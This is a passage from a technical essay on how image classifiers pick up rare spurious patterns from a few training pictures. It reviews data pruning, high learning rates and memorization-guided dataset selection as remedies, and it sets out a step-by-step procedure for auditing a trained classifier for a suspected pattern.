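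Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, also rely on difficulty. They found that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a very small fraction of the pictures that contain the feature, so removing those few can break the link. If a developer can tell which pictures have the feature, the method removes the hardest of them. Otherwise, it removes the hardest pictures in the whole training set. This second version matters most here because it doesn't require knowing what the feature is or which pictures contain it.

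A "handful" in that work means a few of the many pictures that share a feature, so it isn't comparable to the counts for S3 or R3, where only a few pictures contain the pattern at all. Pruning might still work on a rare pattern if the altered pictures rank among the hardest. There is a hint that they could, because in the experiments with a planted letter, adding it to one very easy digit greatly increased how much training on that digit changed the network's error on it. To test this, one could plant S3 in three zeros, rank all 60,000 pictures by difficulty and remove the hardest 1%. A random choice of 600 pictures would include all three altered zeros only about once in a million attempts, so removing all three would be clear evidence for the method. The drawback is that it would also remove 597 other pictures, many of them unusual digits that the network needs.

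A high learning rate is a simpler remedy. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that it reduces reliance on widespread spurious correlations. They trained several types of network on datasets in which between 2.5% and 10% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature, and also on Waterbirds and CelebA. Higher rates improved accuracy on test sets without the correlation, until training became unstable. With a ResNet18, the combined improvement in accuracy, compressibility and use of the real feature was at least as large as from changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties.

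Their explanation depends on the contradicting examples. A network learns the easy spurious feature first, so it classifies most pictures correctly and gets the contradicting ones wrong. A high learning rate makes its raw scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in both right and wrong answers. With two classes and a lead of k for the predicted class, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵏ) when the prediction is right and log(1 + eᵏ) when it is wrong. The loss for a wrong answer is about four times the loss for a right one at k = 1, and about 750 times at k = 5. The contradicting examples then dominate training and push the network away from the spurious feature.

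A rare pattern that occurs in only one class has no exceptions, so this mechanism cannot correct the network. That may also explain an apparent conflict with Suhail and Sethi, who found that higher learning rates increased reliance on a white patch. Their patch matched its class throughout the training data, so it had no exceptions either.

Barsbey and colleagues nevertheless claim strong evidence that high learning rates help with ordinary datasets because they counteract hidden or rare spurious correlations. Their evidence is attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained at low rates relied more on backgrounds and textures, while those trained at high rates relied more on the outlines of objects. But backgrounds such as sky behind aeroplanes are common, not rare. Because the maps were made without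 planted patterns, they cannot show whether a high learning rate changes the effect of three spurious examples.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) selects a small part of the training set instead of removing a few pictures from it. The method first trains a network to rely on the spurious feature, by giving more weight after each epoch to the pictures with the lowest loss. A second network then trains on whatever the first has not explained. A picture's accumulated loss in the first network measures the difficulty of its spurious features, and its accumulated loss in the second measures the difficulty of its real features. The method uses both scores to choose which pictures to keep. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on the selected 10% of the data improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

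This method assumes that most pictures in each class fit the spurious correlation. Its theory says that a network learns the spurious feature before the real one if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and real features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Suppose there are two equal classes and the pattern occurs in 0.05% of one of them. If the absence of the pattern counts as a sign of the other class, α is just over one half and 2α − 1 is 0.0005. The pattern would have to be 2,000 times as strong as the real feature to be learnt first. The first network would normally learn the real feature instead, so its score would no longer isolate the spurious one.

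Selecting 10% of the data could also affect a rare pattern by chance. A selection unrelated to the pattern would drop all three altered pictures 73% of the time. But each one that remained would make up ten times as large a share of the training set as before, and a method that favours informative pictures may be more likely to keep altered pictures.

### Auditing a trained classifier for a suspected pattern

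An auditor needs to suspect a specific pattern, such as a name on an X-ray or a coloured background, and be able to add it to other pictures. If the network outputs probabilities, the audit could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the pattern and the class that it might favour before looking at any results. If the class is unknown, test every class and apply a stricter standard, since with ten classes one is more likely to stand out by chance.

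2. Make controls that resemble the pattern. For a name, use 99 other names in the same typeface and position, and for a background, use other colours of similar brightness. Check that none of them appears in the training data, if it is available.

3. Add the pattern and each control to the same test pictures from the other classes. Record the probabilities of all classes with and without each addition.

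4. Compare the average rise in the probability of the suspected class. If the pattern is no different from the controls, it has only a 1% chance of producing a larger rise than all 99 of them. Also report the spurious score, the spurious test accuracy and the share of wrong answers that go to the suspected class, because a detectable link may be too weak to matter in use.

5. If retraining is possible, train at least five networks with the suspected pictures and five without them, using different seeds. This separates the effect of those pictures from a reaction that any network would have. One trained network can show whether it has the link itself, but not how often the same data would produce it.

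6. If there is a link, search the training set for the pattern and count the pictures that carry it. Remove the pattern or the pictures and retrain from scratch. Where the pattern will keep appearing in use, add it to training pictures from other classes as well, so that it no longer indicates one label.

7. Repeat the same tests on the new network. Clean test accuracy is not enough to confirm the repair, because it would probably have looked normal before.

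A negative result applies only to the pattern and network the auditor tested. It is also weaker evidence if the service returns only its top answer, since one to three spurious examples may shift the probabilities without changing any answers.
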